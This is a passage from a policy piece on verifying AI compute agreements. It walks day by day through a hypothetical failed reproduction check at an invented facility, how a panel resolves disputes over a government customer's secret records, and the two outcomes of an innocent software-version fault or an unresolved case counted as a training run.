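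Proving a leak is difficult, since a rival's similar model might come from a hacker, a former employee or independent research. The limits on released summaries would help investigators. If the monthly forms gave an inspectorate only about 98 bits a year, they could not have carried a terabyte of weights. Investigators could then concentrate on people, hidden transmitters and faults in the auditing room.

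During the inquiry, the parties could remove a suspected inspector or device and pause new disclosures for a fixed time, perhaps two weeks. The instruments should keep recording throughout, because if an allegation of a leak could stop measurement, a cheater would have good reason to make one up.

### A failed check at the invented facility

Suppose a random check selects the hour starting at noon on day 12, shortly after the technician replaced the failed drive. The record is now 40 days old. The operator says the work belongs to its government customer. The days below count from the failed check.

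On day 0, the record matches its fingerprint, but the re-run produces different answers. All three clusters return this same finding, and both sides receive the result "unresolved". A hold automatically covers the pod's remaining records, about 4.9 petabytes, and the sealed maintenance log from day 12.

On day 1, the clusters repeat the work from a backup copy on other hardware and get the same result, so a damaged drive or a faulty cluster is an unlikely explanation. The next step would reveal which setting caused the mismatch.

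**On day 2**, the operator objects because telling the inspectorate whose work this was would reveal which pod the government was renting. It chooses "another party's secret" as its ground and names the customer only to the panel. As an alternative, it offers to skip that step and have 20 more random hours from the same pod checked, with only the number of failures released.

On day 3, the panel hears from the customer in private. A government representative argues that a foreign intelligence service could use details of the software to plan an attack.

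On day 4, the panel rejects any argument about relevance, because the agreement covers every pod and the hour was chosen at random. It accepts that the settings are secret and chooses the operator's alternative. It also orders one extra check of the pod each day until the dispute ends.

**Day 6.** The clusters finish the 20 checks.

#### If the cause was a fault

All 20 hours reproduce exactly, so a long secret training run is very unlikely. On day 7, the operator's engineers compare the failed hour with the maintenance log. They find that the server loaded a newer version of the inference software when it restarted after the drive replacement. The operator's inventory updates only at night, so its records for the rest of that day named the old version.

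On day 8, the operator submits the correct version to the auditing environment, and all three clusters reproduce the record. This is strong evidence because the network tap fixed the record's contents 48 days earlier, so the operator could not have altered the answers to fit a new explanation.

The panel closes the case on day 9 as an error in the operator's declaration. The operator pays for the extra checks and has to record software versions at every restart. The inspectorate learns that a restart caused the problem and can probably connect the pod with that day's repair ticket, but it still doesn't know who the customer is.

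#### If nobody can explain it

Eleven of the 20 hours fail. Random faults are very unlikely to produce this result, but a systematic error in the logs might. The agreement allows the operator three attempts to correct its settings. By day 10, the operator has used all three, and the records still can't be reproduced.

The panel then orders a cleared expert to read the record on site and answer ten fixed questions. The government has three days to object and does so on day 13, because the record contains military intelligence. The panel gives the government until day 16 to propose an alternative, such as examining the pod's cables and running a memory test, but the government does not reply.

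On day 17, the panel finds that the operator has not shown that the pod did only inference. The agreement therefore treats the pod's last 90 days as a single training run of about 9.3 × 10²³ operations. Under a limit of 10²⁵, this would be less than a tenth of what is allowed, so the operator might accept the finding to keep its secret. Under the draft treaty's thresholds, it would count as an unapproved run just below the size that is banned outright, and the two governments would have to decide how to respond.

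The finding could still be wrong, because the government may have used the pod for permitted intelligence work and preferred the penalty to showing anyone the record. The hold stays in place for an agreed period after the ruling so that the government can still decide to disclose the record. If the record then reproduces with the correct settings, the panel withdraws the finding and removes the operations from the site's account.
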